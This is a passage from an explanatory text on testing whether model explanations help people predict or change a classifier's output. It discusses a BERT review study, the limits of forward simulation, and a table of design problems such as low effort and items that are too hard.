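| The same weights and a list of 40 telling words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The simpler model was a linear one that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT, and the list gave the 20 words that counted most toward each class. People who had seen this list lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the group without explanations (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). They were no better at predicting BERT's output. The interval for the effect on simulation accuracy runs from −6.9 to +3.6 points, which rules out a benefit of even 4 points. This explanation was the most useful in the study, but a researcher who tested it only with forward simulation would have rejected it.

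It is easier to influence an output than to predict it. Suppose a model adds up the weights of 100 words and outputs "fake" if the total is above zero. Someone who has learned five of the weights can't tell whether the total is positive, because it depends mostly on the other 95 words. But if "family" is one of the five and counts toward "fake", deleting it will lower the total whatever the other words are. Arora and colleagues similarly argue that people may learn a few associations without understanding how all the factors combine.

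Unfaithful explanations can't account for all the failures to predict. The study also showed participants the actual word weights of a simple linear model. Simulation accuracy was 54.5% with the weights and 53.1% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. These explanations were accurate, but there were too many weights to learn from 20 reviews.

Participants were paid $20, plus 10 cents for each correct prediction and 20 cents for each output they changed, which may have led them to put more effort into editing. They could also succeed at editing without deep understanding, by trying words from the list and watching the confidence fall. But the group without explanations could experiment in the same way, so the list itself must have helped.

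When explanations don't improve prediction, a researcher should consider several other causes before blaming the explanations:

| Possible cause | What to look for | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Very short reading times, careless answers | Pay an accuracy bonus or supervise some participants |
| Too few participants | A confidence interval that includes a worthwhile benefit | Recruit more people |
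| Items too hard | Scores near chance, even with help that is known to be good | Use simpler items, or ones closer to the learning examples |
| Items too easy | High scores without explanations | Replace items that people can predict without help |
| Unfamiliar format | Wrong answers to questions about a sample explanation | Improve the tutorial |
| Forgetting | Better predictions when people can consult the examples | Provide a reference sheet |

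More than one cause can apply to the same study. Schoenegger and colleagues think their items were hard because detectors can rely on many subtle features of a text, while a film review often contains a few words that obviously express an opinion. Their study was also small, and participants were paid a flat sum.

In the experiment with curves, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighted area and never mentioned the shape of the curve. Six of them had fully correct heatmaps. These people may not have understood what the heatmap was for, and a more correct one would not have helped them. Baer and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't fully verify how much effort online participants made.

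The most direct way to check whether the test can detect a good explanation is to add a group that receives help known to be good, such as a plain statement of the model's rule. If this group doesn't beat the baseline, the test can't detect a good explanation, and a null result for any other explanation means very little. If nobody knows the model's rule, a researcher can run the check on a simple model built with a known rule, using the same format and instructions.

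The group with fully correct heatmaps scored 19 points above guessing, which gives a rough idea of how much an explanation can improve scores in such a test. A real method that conveyed half as much would add about 10 points, which a study with 30 people per group could easily miss.
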